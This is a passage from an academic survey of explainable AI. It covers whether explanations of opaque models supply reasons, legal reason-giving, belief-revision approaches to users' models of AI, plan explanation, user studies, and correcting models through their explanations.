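Baum and colleagues want the system to give Herbert its motivating reasons, the considerations that whoever made the recommendation took to favour it. Philosophers contrast these with normative reasons, which are facts that actually favour an action. Someone who eats spinach because they wrongly believe it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason, but the iron isn't a normative reason. Baum and colleagues don't think a system needs awareness to have motivating reasons. On what they call a functional picture, a piece of information is a motivating reason if it played the right part in producing the output.

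However, Herbert needs to know that people like April tend to leave early, and to have some evidence for it. He can then weigh that fact himself, whether or not the system treated it as a reason against her. Baum and colleagues concede that other kinds of explanation could work if Herbert interprets them properly.

Herbert has to know what the system predicts before he can treat any influential factor as a consideration for or against April. Suppose LIME lists Yale and the foreign language as factors that lowered her score. If the company trained the system to predict how long employees stay, the list suggests that she might leave. If the company trained it to copy earlier managers' decisions, the list may mean only that those managers turned down people with the same background.

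Someone can therefore use an explanation to find a reason for a decision even if the model had none. This may be why Peters, who denies that explanation systems have a regulative effect, can be optimistic about them in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). The paper argues, against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, that explainable AI can supply public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs in science. A scientist who learns which feature of an image drove a classification can ask whether that feature is good evidence without settling how the classifier represented it.

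### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the view defended by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues. Philosophers have two main families of theories about what makes something a reason explanation, and Graff argues that explanations of opaque models do not qualify under either.

According to one family of theories, deciding for a reason requires the right causes or dispositions inside the decision-maker. A manager who rejects someone for inexperience takes inexperience to count against hiring, and this attitude helps to produce the rejection. Graff finds it unclear how the states of an opaque model could ground such an attitude. The model's score falls when "trainee" appears, but a thermostat's output also changes with the temperature, and few people would say that the thermostat takes cold to count in favour of heating the room. Baum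 and colleagues' functional account avoids the problem by not requiring the attitude, but they then need to say what distinguishes a reason from any other input that affects an output.

The other family of theories is interpretative. On these theories, a reason explanation makes a decision look sensible from the decision-maker's point of view, without anyone having to find a matching internal state. They suit Zerilli's argument better because it relies on interpretation. But Graff argues that whoever gives such an explanation must also be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker took the reason to favour the decision. The decision-maker must have recognisable beliefs and concerns for those answers to describe.

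A manager asked why inexperience matters might answer that new staff will work alone at night. Asked why a training course wouldn't solve the problem, the manager might say that the last two people who took it still needed supervision. For the wolf classifier, the only answer to "why does snow count in favour of a wolf?" is that the training photographs of wolves had snow in them. That explains how the classifier came to depend on snow, but it doesn't give the classifier a reason to answer "wolf".

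Graff's standard may be demanding even for people. A clerk who rejects an application because the rules require five years' experience may not know why they require five. But the clerk understands what it is to follow a rule, and someone could persuade the clerk that this applicant is an exception, which nobody can do with LIME or the model it explains.

### Language models that answer the questions

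Language models can answer questions of this kind fluently. Someone could ask one why it ranked an applicant low, why experience matters for the post, and why a course wouldn't make up for the lack of it. Whether the answers meet Graff's requirement depends on which system made the decision.

The requirement is still unmet if a separate recruitment model produced the score and the language model only writes the letters. The language model can describe the concerns a sensible employer would have, but the score may not be based on any of them. The language model's answers would then express an invented point of view, and their fluency would make this harder to notice.

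A language model that ranked the applicant itself is a harder case. Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and the prediction tests suggest that they only partly are. For example, GPT-5.2 broke the principle it had cited in the dilemma about the car. People also give inaccurate answers, so occasional errors can't disqualify a reason-giver. If a model's answers remained accurate over many cases and follow-up questions, an interpretative theory would have little basis to deny that it sometimes gives reasons.

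The causal objection would remain. A model can learn from text how people talk about reasons without having whatever attitude makes a consideration someone's reason. Finding the pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add two numbers falls far short of finding one through which a model counts inexperience against an applicant. Graff's argument is therefore strong against LIME and similar methods, but much less decisive against a language model that explains its own decision.

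### What it would take to be committed

Peters's argument needs more, because a manager who gives a reason also becomes committed to it. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) asks what a commitment is and how anyone could tell whether an AI system has one.

Fleig-Goldstein, following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, holds that someone committed to a norm must be ready to criticise themselves, or accept criticism, when they fall short, and to try to do better. A commitment is more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. People can remain committed to a norm they break, as when someone admits to doing too little about climate change, and they can follow a norm without being committed to it. Being prone to develop a tendency isn't enough either, since someone at risk of becoming hooked on social media is not committed to scrolling.

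This gives four combinations:

| | Follows the norm | Breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed to it** | Deserves praise | Open to blame |
| **Not committed to it** | Merely conforms | Incompetent, not accountable |

A recruitment model that happens to rank people by experience merely conforms to that standard. If it starts ranking them by age after retraining, engineers should fix it, but there would be no point in reproaching it. GPT-5.2's inconsistency doesn't show whether it merely conforms or is committed, since committed people are inconsistent too. What happens after someone points out the inconsistency would be more revealing. A language model may apologise and give a consistent answer, but unless the system stores the correction, the next conversation starts without it.

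Fleig-Goldstein thinks it will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future to find a commitment by looking inside the network for a belief that the norm ought to be followed. Researchers have trained programs called probes to detect from a language model's internal numbers whether it treats a statement as true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that these probes can fail on changes as basic as adding "not" to a sentence. Another proposal uses the probability that a model will assent to a statement to measure how strongly the model believes it. That works only if the model aims only to report the truth, so the measure can't distinguish a belief from a lie.

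Fleig-Goldstein therefore proposes a behavioural test. It uses a standard of rationality that asks how well a strategy serves a goal in a given environment. Let $c$ be the system's internal limits, such as its memory, and $S_c$ the strategies it can carry out within them. The best strategy is

$$s^*(c) = \arg\max_{s \in S_c} V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ measures how well strategy $s$ serves the goal. When the limits change, the best strategy usually changes as well. A system has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal if it switches strategy appropriately, so that it keeps doing as well as its new limits allow. He argues that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment. The commitment is stronger if the system keeps adapting under a wider range of limits.

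For example, suppose a language model reads whole CVs to rank applicants by relevant experience, and an engineer then halves the amount of text it can process. If the system were committed to judging experience, it would go straight to the employment history and skip the hobbies. If it kept reading from the top and ran out of room before reaching the applicant's last two jobs, it would have shown only a habit that used to give good results. The test doesn't require finding a belief about experience in the network, just as a memory test can show how much someone remembers without identifying the brain cells involved.

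The capacity is less clearly sufficient for a commitment. A chess program can search fewer moves when it has less time and still play about as well as the time allows. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, the program would have at least a weak commitment to winning, yet it needn't be able to accept criticism, which was part of having a commitment. The test seems better at detecting flexible pursuit of a goal than the view that one ought to pursue it.

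Even a system that passed the test might not be a reason-giver in Peters's sense. It could have been committed to judging experience all along, so its explanation would be true but would have changed nothing. To detect a regulative effect, researchers would have to run the test before and after the system gave its reason and see whether the commitment became stronger.

### What the law uses reasons for

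Legal systems also ask for reasons in order to influence the people who give them. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes of reason-giving in law and ask which an explanation of a model can serve. The table summarises their analysis.

| Purpose | With a human decision-maker | With an explained model |
|---|---|---|
| Better and fairer decisions | Having to justify a decision makes people slower and more careful | Largely lost |
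| Due process | People learn what to challenge, and a court can review the record | Weak, because explanations are often unreliable or hard to understand |
| Respect for human agency | Treats both sides as people who can act on reasons | Lost for the decision-maker, doubtful for the person affected |
| Authority | People accept decisions more readily, and earlier reasons bind the decision-maker | People accept decisions, but nothing binds the model |

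Having to give reasons restrains human decision-makers through social pressure, which doesn't act on a model. A judge who expects to publish reasons may reject an outcome that they can't defend, so the requirement can improve a decision before anyone asks for an explanation. Judges also care about their reputation and about what a higher court will think. Jurors usually don't have to give reasons, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that the law restrains them by making them deliberate with each other.

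Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren think that authority is the only purpose explanations of models serve well, perhaps better than human explanations do. They cite a Microsoft study which found that GPT-4 could explain its outputs coherently even when the outputs were wrong or nonsensical. *Lost in Translation* (2023), their longer article, describes the danger that such explanations can win trust without serving the other functions of reason-giving, which help to make a system deserve that trust.

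Their verdict on due process seems too harsh. An applicant who learns that the model recorded two years' experience instead of seven can correct the mistake without knowing what experience was meant to show. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises the stronger worry that the right to explanation is itself in doubt, because many of the purposes people want it for seem to require information about reasons, which opaque systems may be unable to give. But people could still have a right to know the causes of a decision, which would be enough to expose a wrong date or reliance on a postcode.

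Explanations might also restore some of the restraint by influencing the people around the model. Herbert may change his mind when he reads an explanation, and a company that has to publish its model's main factors may hesitate to use postcodes. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations could influence designers and others but suspect that the effect is smaller. They don't measure the effect, which probably varies with how much a company has to lose.

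### Trust that nothing supports

Peters's practical worry is about this kind of authority. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that she is prescribing flu medicine because of the patient's sneezing and headache. According to Peters, the patient accepts this partly because the doctor seems to take on the role of someone who holds those reasons and will think and act accordingly. That expectation is usually fair, since most people who give reasons can at least govern themselves by them. A program that prints "sneezing, headache, therefore flu" may lead the patient to expect the same, but it can't make the diagnostic model conform to what it printed. Graff similarly worries that calling the outputs of explanation systems "reasons" will create false expectations and possibly lead people to rely on the systems too much.

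Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, predicted that people would see a system that explains its decisions as an agent acting for reasons, and would therefore blame it when the reasons were bad. Developers could then use the system as a scapegoat. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested one part of this prediction, the effect of explanations on blame, in the first of three studies. The three studies had 1,153 participants in total.

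Simple explanations did not change how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. When an explanation was plainly discriminatory, for instance by citing race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. Across the three studies, how fair or harmful a decision seemed had little or no effect on blame towards machines. That blame depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all, and those who did blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans.

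These results count against the scapegoat prediction, at least for short explanations, and they fit poorly with Peters's account. If people heard a discriminatory explanation as an agent's own reason, they would presumably hold it against the agent. But blame for a past decision differs from trust in the next one. A patient might think it silly to blame a diagnostic program and still assume that it will keep using the symptoms it listed. The experiment on explanations compared reactions to harmful decisions and didn't test what people expected the system to do later.

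The evidence on trust shows that explanations can persuade people without informing them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues as showing that people comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with an empty justification, much as in Langer's photocopier experiment. In Hong and Roth's small study, GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also discuss a 2017 review by Ingrid Nunes and Dietmar Jannach, which found that research on explanations increasingly aimed to make users trust a system or accept its advice, while work on showing how systems reach their outputs had levelled off or declined. That balance may have changed since then.

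None of this shows that people trust explanations for the reason Peters gives, which is that they expect a system to govern itself. They might just find a fluent sentence reassuring. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants that the program writing the explanations has no influence on the model making the decisions. If Peters is right, their trust should fall, and they should become less confident that the next decision will fit the last explanation. If fluency is responsible, the information should have much less effect.

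Peters thinks users should get that information anyway, but worries that it could do harm. Opaque systems are often very accurate, and people who stop trusting the explanations may also stop following good advice. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone and a diagnostic system is right 90% of the time. If a warning leads the doctor to ignore the system in a random half of cases, accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. A doctor who instead checked the doubtful cases more carefully could do better than the system alone.

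Peters leaves this trade-off to future research. Part of the problem is that people can't learn how accurate the decisions are from a general warning about explanations. A diagnostic program could display its record on past patients next to the diagnosis, with a separate note that the listed symptoms are another program's estimate of what produced the diagnosis and do not constrain the model's decisions. A doctor would then have a reason to rely on the diagnosis even without believing the explanation.

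## How people can revise their beliefs about a model

A doctor who knows that the symptoms listed beside a diagnosis are another program's estimate of what led to it can treat the list as a hypothesis about the diagnostic model. If another patient has the same symptoms and the model gives a different diagnosis, the hypothesis was wrong or incomplete, and the doctor can look for a better one. A better hypothesis can help the doctor predict what the model will do, though it doesn't change the model.

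### Explanations that survive new cases

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, define a successful explanation of a model's behaviour as one that leaves the recipient with an understanding that further cases do not contradict. They compare this to hiding a ball under a cup. Someone who believes that hidden objects continue to exist will have nothing to correct when the cup is lifted.

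This definition does not require faithfulness. Jacovi and colleagues think it is probably too much to ask for an explanation to be both completely faithful and readable, and they point out that people accept each other's explanations without any guarantee of correctness. They propose searching for contradictions instead, with society or regulators setting a limit on the effort. The explanation is good enough if the search finds none, and finding one "is not a failure state", because the person can adjust their understanding and try again.

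How large the budget has to be depends on how often the explanation misleads. If it predicts a share $p$ of the model's decisions wrongly, and someone checks $n$ decisions picked at random, the chance of finding no contradiction is

$$(1-p)^n$$

In the made-up reoffending example, a model relied on ethnicity and its explanation cited age, which predicted 90% of the decisions correctly. Someone who checks one record has a 90% chance of noticing nothing wrong, and would need to check 29 to bring that chance below 5%. A rejected job applicant usually sees only the decision that the explanation was built to fit, and so has almost nothing to test it against. An auditor with the company's files has a much better chance of finding an error, especially by picking out cases in which age and ethnicity predict different decisions, because one such case is enough to show that the explanation is wrong.

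People can also form a false belief from a true explanation. Jacovi and colleagues draw on research showing that people understand behaviour in terms of what an actor believes and wants, even when the actor is a moving shape on a screen. When an explanation leaves out some of this information, people fill it in themselves. Suppose a model labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an attribution method highlights the word "Mexican". One reader may conclude that the model is reacting to the country, and another that it is reacting to the kind of food. The highlighting fits both conclusions, but they lead to different expectations about how the model will treat reviews that say "Best Indian" or "Best fish".

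Some explanation methods identify concepts inside a network instead of highlighting parts of the input. One might report that a model called a cat a carnivore because it detected whiskers. The reader will assume this means the cat's whiskers, but the model may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. If it also reported whiskers in a photograph with similar grass and no whiskers, the reader could see the misunderstanding and revise the belief. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want explanation systems to state the intended contrast, to name both the thing in the input and how the model represented it, and to let people follow up contradictions. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave open how many rounds of correction a typical user would tolerate.

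### Writing the beliefs down

Someone who finds a contradiction has to decide which belief to give up. Belief-change theory is the branch of logic that studies this choice. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots. This person infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. They must give up one of their old beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which.

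The standard version of the theory, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, distinguishes three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. AGM lists conditions, called postulates, that the result of a rational revision should meet, but it doesn't prescribe a procedure for reaching that result.

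Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, apply this approach to explanations of models that sort cases into classes. They propose a knowledge base with two kinds of entry. Known cases pair inputs with the model's decisions. Explanatory rules are more general, such as "high income means approve", and come from an explanation method that may be imprecise. They treat a user's feedback as another rule.

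To measure how well a rule fits the model, let $D_r$ be the known cases that meet the condition of rule $r$, let $M(x)$ be the model's decision on case $x$, and let $C_r$ be the set of decisions that the rule allows. The rule's coherence with the model is

$$\frac{\left|\{x \in D_r : M(x) \in C_r\}\right|}{\left|D_r\right|}$$

Whoever keeps the record can choose a threshold, $\tau$, and tolerate sets of rules whose coherence reaches it. Rago and Martinez mostly set $\tau$ at 1, which allows no exceptions. They prove that if the record lists every known case correctly, a set of rules has full coherence exactly when it doesn't contradict any of those cases. An auditor can therefore check the rules against a log of past decisions without running the model again.

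Three of the postulates they discuss matter most here. Success requires the revised record to incorporate the feedback. Consistency requires that no two entries in the revised record give incompatible decisions for the same case. Relevance allows the revision to remove an entry only if that entry helps create a conflict with the feedback.

Whether feedback should always be accepted in full, a property called success, depends on who gives it. Rago and Martinez describe three settings. During development, a single developer is debugging the model, and the developer's feedback overrides the record. During evaluation, a small group of users, such as domain experts, refines the model, and neither their feedback nor the record automatically takes priority. After deployment, the record takes priority because feedback comes from many users, some of whom may already have received the existing explanations.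 For evaluation and deployment, Rago and Martinez prefer weaker forms of success, which allow a rule to be rejected or only partly accepted. They warn that partial acceptance can introduce bias, for instance if a rule about the whole population is applied only to an ethnic minority.

### Three loan applicants

An invented loan model shows how this works. The record contains three decisions:

| Applicant | Income | Age | Savings | Model's decision |
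|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | High | Old | None | Approve |
| Ben | High | Young | None | Reject |
| Carl | Low | Old | None | Reject |

An explanation method has added the rule "high income means approve". The rule covers Ana and Ben but is right only about Ana, so its coherence is 1/2.

A user who notices Ben's rejection now proposes the rule "high income and young means reject". This rule fits the known cases but contradicts the explanation. Narrowing the explanation to "high income and old means approve" removes the conflict and keeps what was correct about older people. Deleting the explanation would also remove the conflict, but it would lose that correct part. After the narrowing, both rules in the record have a coherence of 1.

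The postulates need some adjustment to produce this result. Under Rago and Martinez's first definition of relevance, a revision can only remove whole rules, but they suggest a looser version for cases where narrowing a rule would be better. They also favour a weak form of consistency, which requires only that a consistent record stay consistent. This record was inconsistent from the start, because the explanation already conflicted with Ben's rejection, so only the stricter form would require anyone to repair it.

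If another user then offers the opposite rule, "high income and young means approve", it contradicts both Ben's case and the rule just added to the record.

In development, the new rule replaces the earlier rule about young people, and the recorded decision in Ben's case changes from "reject" to "approve". In evaluation, the people running the process might keep the known cases fixed and let the rules change. Ben's rejection then stays, and each user can keep part of what they proposed. The recorded rules could be that young people with high incomes are rejected if they have no savings and approved if they do. In deployment, the existing rule already covers every young person with a high income, so the new rule adds nothing to the record.

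| Setting | Recorded decision for Ben | Recorded rule for someone like Ben with savings | What the model decides about Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Evaluation | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Deployment | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Other outcomes are possible in evaluation, because the postulates only narrow the range of results. Rago and Martinez leave the detailed procedures to future work and haven't tested the proposal with users. Almeida and Casals note that exact revision under AGM is computationally intractable in the worst case, so large records could also be a practical problem.

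### When the record and the model drift apart

The model rejects Ben in every setting. Rago and Martinez stress that the revisions are "not performed over the model itself", and that after enough of them the record may differ substantially from the model. In the development setting, Ben is the only applicant with a known decision whom the newly accepted rule covers. The rule wrongly predicts that the model will approve him, so its coherence with the model is 0. Rago and Martinez suggest using a measure like this to decide when the model needs retraining. Until the model is retrained, a loan officer who relies on the record would promise Ben a loan that the model will reject.

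A human lender who accepted the same correction would probably try to apply it to the next young applicant. Here the correction changes only the record, for the reason Peters gives about explanation systems in general.

The example also shows that the proposal is ambiguous. "High income and young means approve" could be a claim about what the model does or a demand about what it should do. The claim is false, and trust in the developer, however strong, is not a good reason to overwrite a logged decision with it. The rule may still be entirely reasonable as a demand, in which case it belongs in the instructions for retraining. Keeping claims and demands in separate lists would avoid confusion, because if one record holds both, a low coherence score might mean either that people have misunderstood the model or that the model needs fixing.

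The compromise in the evaluation setting has a different weakness. None of the three applicants has savings, so nobody has seen how the model treats a young person with savings. Under Rago and Martinez's definition, a rule is coherent if no known case falls under it, so the new rule passes without a test. Running the model on Ben's application with some savings added would take seconds. New evidence about a model is often that quick to get, unlike evidence about where Pedro was born, so people with access to the model should collect it before negotiating over the rules.

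### What people give up when beliefs conflict

Rago and Martinez also co-wrote *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou et al., 2025), a study of how people revise beliefs without any formal rules. Participants received short everyday problems. In one, they are told that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and that a particular person is worried. They then learn that this person had no difficulty concentrating. They can restore consistency by giving up the general rule or by deciding that the person wasn't worried.

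In the first experiment, 62 people explained nine such contradictions in their own words. Of the explanations that the researchers could classify, 83% implied that the rule needed changing, for example because some people cope well with worry, and 17% implied that the fact was wrong. In the second experiment, 60 other people received explanations of this kind, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and said which beliefs they would keep, alter or discard. Of the classifiable answers, 86% changed a rule or made other broad changes.

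Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions non-minimal because, they argue, a rule contains more information than a single fact. But they acknowledge that either choice is acceptable under classical theories for sets of beliefs like these. The explanations in the second experiment also described exceptions to the rules, which pointed participants towards changing the rules.

In a third experiment, again with 60 people, the researchers replaced each general rule with four statements about specific cases. Participants could drop one statement and keep the others, so the researchers could count directly how often people changed more than they needed to. This happened in 67% of the classifiable answers.

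| Problem | Changes needed | Average number made |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, contradicted | 1 | 2.14 |
| Two rules, one contradicted | 1 | 2.87 |
| Two rules, both contradicted | At most 2 | 3.81 |

This isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who hears that one worried person could concentrate because of a good coping strategy has some reason to doubt that worry will stop others from concentrating. A loan officer who learns that Ben's high income didn't help him might reasonably become less sure about other young applicants, and about the explanation method that missed the exception. Under the relevance postulate, the officer would keep every rule that doesn't strictly conflict with Ben's case, which seems too trusting when the rules come from an unreliable method.

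The opposite risk is that people give up too much. A user who abandons "high income means approve" altogether loses a good prediction about people like Ana. Vasileiou and colleagues' main categories group altering a rule with discarding it, so the percentages don't show how often people would narrow the explanation, as in the formal example. None of the problems concerned an AI model, and the design assumed that participants would accept the new information, whereas users of a real system can dismiss a surprising decision as a glitch.

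### Explaining by correcting the user's picture

In the loan example, people start with a rule about the model and improve it as decisions come in. Researchers in planning, the part of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions, have developed an approach in which the system corrects the user's beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) observe in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a plan often looks strange because the user has a different picture of the situation. A rescue robot may take a long route through a damaged building because rubble blocks the short one, while its commander has only a map from before the disaster. The robot can explain its route by telling the commander about the rubble.

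Formally, let $H$ be the user's picture of the robot's task, $\pi$ the robot's plan and $C(\pi, H)$ the cost that the plan appears to have in that picture. An explanation is a set of corrections $E$ after which no other plan looks cheaper:

$$C(\pi, H + E) = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi', H + E)$$

Correcting every difference between the commander's picture and the robot's always works if the plan really is the robot's best, but it may give the commander a lot of irrelevant detail. A system can instead search for the smallest set of corrections that explains the plan. But corrections chosen to explain the current plan can make an earlier one look wrong again, so a robot that works with someone for a long time may have to reveal more.

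The same group tested the idea with people from a university in two studies, reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). In one, participants played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's map. The 12 who only had to show that their plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference between the maps. The 10 who also had to keep the information to a minimum mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that was sufficient. In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a mistake and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for explanations usually judged the plans correctly, but the paper doesn't compare them with people who had to judge the same plans without explanations.

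The robot could also avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that already looked best on the commander's map. Such plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the plans that were really best, which needed 2.5 corrections. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. In this line of research, a robot that does what people expect is the closest parallel to a manager who lives up to a stated reason. Here, meeting expectations nearly tripled the plan's cost, and people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

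*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that the original work on model reconciliation assumed the system knew what the user believed. In practice the system can only estimate the user's beliefs, and if the estimate is wrong, its correction may not help. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that the method assumes the user makes perfectly rational decisions, although it has proved useful in many cases where that isn't true.

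Opaque models pose a harder problem. The robot's planner works from explicit statements about corridors and rubble, so a program can compare them with the commander's beliefs one by one. A loan model built as a neural network has nothing that corresponds to the statement "young applicants need savings". An explanation method would first have to extract that statement, and if it were false, the user would adopt a false belief about the model. Researchers have continued to develop the approach for systems with explicit models. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) uses it to tell people why a task has no solution, in settings such as warehouse automation.

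Reconciliation also assumes that the user, rather than the model, is mistaken. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, by Rago, Li and Toni, treats explanation as a dispute in which arguments can come from both the model and the person. This suits a loan decision better, because the applicant may know of an error in the model's data.

### Whether explanations improve people's beliefs

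Experiments on how explanations affect people's beliefs about a model have had mixed results. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which people who learned how a music recommender worked formed more accurate beliefs about it and were more satisfied with its choices. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews several studies. Explanations helped people judge whether a stock-price classifier was right, but in image classification, implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy. Other work found that explanations made people more willing to accept wrong outputs.

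People can underestimate a model when its explanation seems implausible. The explanation may faithfully describe a model that is accurate but works in a strange way, or it may misdescribe a model that works sensibly. In the second case, people lower their opinion of the model when they should doubt the explanation.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants checked boxes that a model had placed on images. They agreed with 80% of the correctly placed boxes and 18% of the misplaced ones. The order in which they saw good and bad examples had little effect on the quality of their feedback, although seeing many failures early may have made them rely on the model less. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that first impressions don't stop users from revising their beliefs about a model case by case.

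Some models are also easier to form beliefs about than others. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a 2019 study of 25 participants by Gagan Bansal and colleagues identified three changes that improve people's mental models: removing irrelevant features, making the model's errors less random and simplifying the boundary between its decisions. All three require changing the model or its inputs, so a program that only explains the model from outside cannot make them.

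The most detailed recent evidence concerns people who read more into an explanation than it contains. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time:

- bars showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the score, calculated with SHAP,
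- the smallest set of changes that would have led to a different result, and
- curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

People correctly read what each explanation displayed. But when the researchers asked for something it didn't display, they seldom said that the information was missing. All nine used the steepness or shape of the curves to work out which features had mattered most to the applicant's score, which the curves can't show. One participant looked at three features that had lowered the score and concluded that their values were too low and should be raised. The bars didn't show which direction of change would improve the score, so lowering the values further might have helped just as much.

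Seeing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these beliefs. One participant had ranked the features from the curves, found that the bars gave a similar ranking, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't make sense of the bars and ignored them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never told people what was wrong with their earlier reasoning. These participants added new information without giving up any earlier beliefs (called "contraction" in belief-change theory).

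Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first tells users when an explanation can't answer their question, and why, before showing them one that can. They borrowed the idea from research on teaching, which found that students are more likely to drop a misconception if a text names it, refutes it and offers an alternative. In an online study, 316 people practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of correct answers.

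| Help during practice | People who saw bars | People who saw curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short written note | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that said what the explanation couldn't show | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from questions that couldn't be answered from the explanation. For people who saw bars, the reported figures imply that accuracy on those questions rose from about 37% with the note to 73% with the full chatbot. Accuracy on the other questions rose from 68% to 80%.

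The groups with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study and had to ask at least ten questions during practice, so some of their advantage over the group with a note may come from extra practice. Extra practice can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, since both took about 16 minutes. Telling people that a belief is unsupported seems to be much more effective at changing it when they have something to replace it with.

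These participants learned what they could and couldn't conclude from an explanation, which is different from learning what the model will do. Hong and Roth tested prediction directly and found that explanations made people less likely to assume that the model would repeat its earlier answer, especially when that answer had been wrong. Xuan and colleagues didn't ask their participants to make such predictions with the chatbot's help, so it is unknown whether people who have learned to say "cannot tell" would also get better at predicting the model's next decision.

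## How people can correct a model through its explanations

A loan officer who has worked out that a model rejects young applicants without savings can better predict its next decision, but the model will go on rejecting them. To change the model, a person uses an explanation method to see what a prediction depended on and marks any unacceptable reason as wrong. Engineers then turn the mark into new training examples or a training penalty, retrain the model and test whether its decisions have changed.

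### A horse classifier that relied on a watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that needed this kind of correction. It sorted photographs from a standard collection of 9,963 images and recognised horses very accurately. The researchers calculated how much each pixel contributed to the model's output and displayed the results as a heat map. For some horse pictures, the map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing it greatly lowered the model's score for "horse", and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The accuracy figures had not revealed the fault because the test pictures came from the same collection.

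A year earlier, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) had proposed a way to correct such faults, called explanatory interactive learning. Its program, CAIPI, shows a person one prediction at a time with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right answer. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the person marks it. CAIPI then makes copies of the case with the marked part changed and the answer kept the same, adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

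A small invented version of the horse problem shows what the copies have to contain. Suppose there are 100 horse pictures, 20 of them tagged, and 100 untagged car pictures. A reviewer marks the tag as irrelevant in all 20, and the program adds a copy of each with the tag removed.

| Training data | Tagged horses | Untagged horses | Tagged cars | Untagged cars | Share of tagged pictures showing a horse |
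|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| With untagged copies of the 20 horses | 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| With tagged copies of 20 cars as well | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 50% |

The untagged copies give the model more practice at recognising horses without the tag. But nothing in the data contradicts the rule that a tagged picture shows a horse, so the model could still mistake the tagged Ferrari for one. Only the tagged cars make the tag useless as a clue. CAIPI can produce them by varying the tag in car pictures too, but someone has to ask for this, and a heat map of an untagged car has no tag to highlight.

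Teso and Kersting tested the copies on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade revealed the correct answer in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without corrections was right 48% of the time. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised accuracy to 82%. The experiment assumed that a reviewer would spot every patch.

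### Penalizing a forbidden reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the quantity that training minimises, called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

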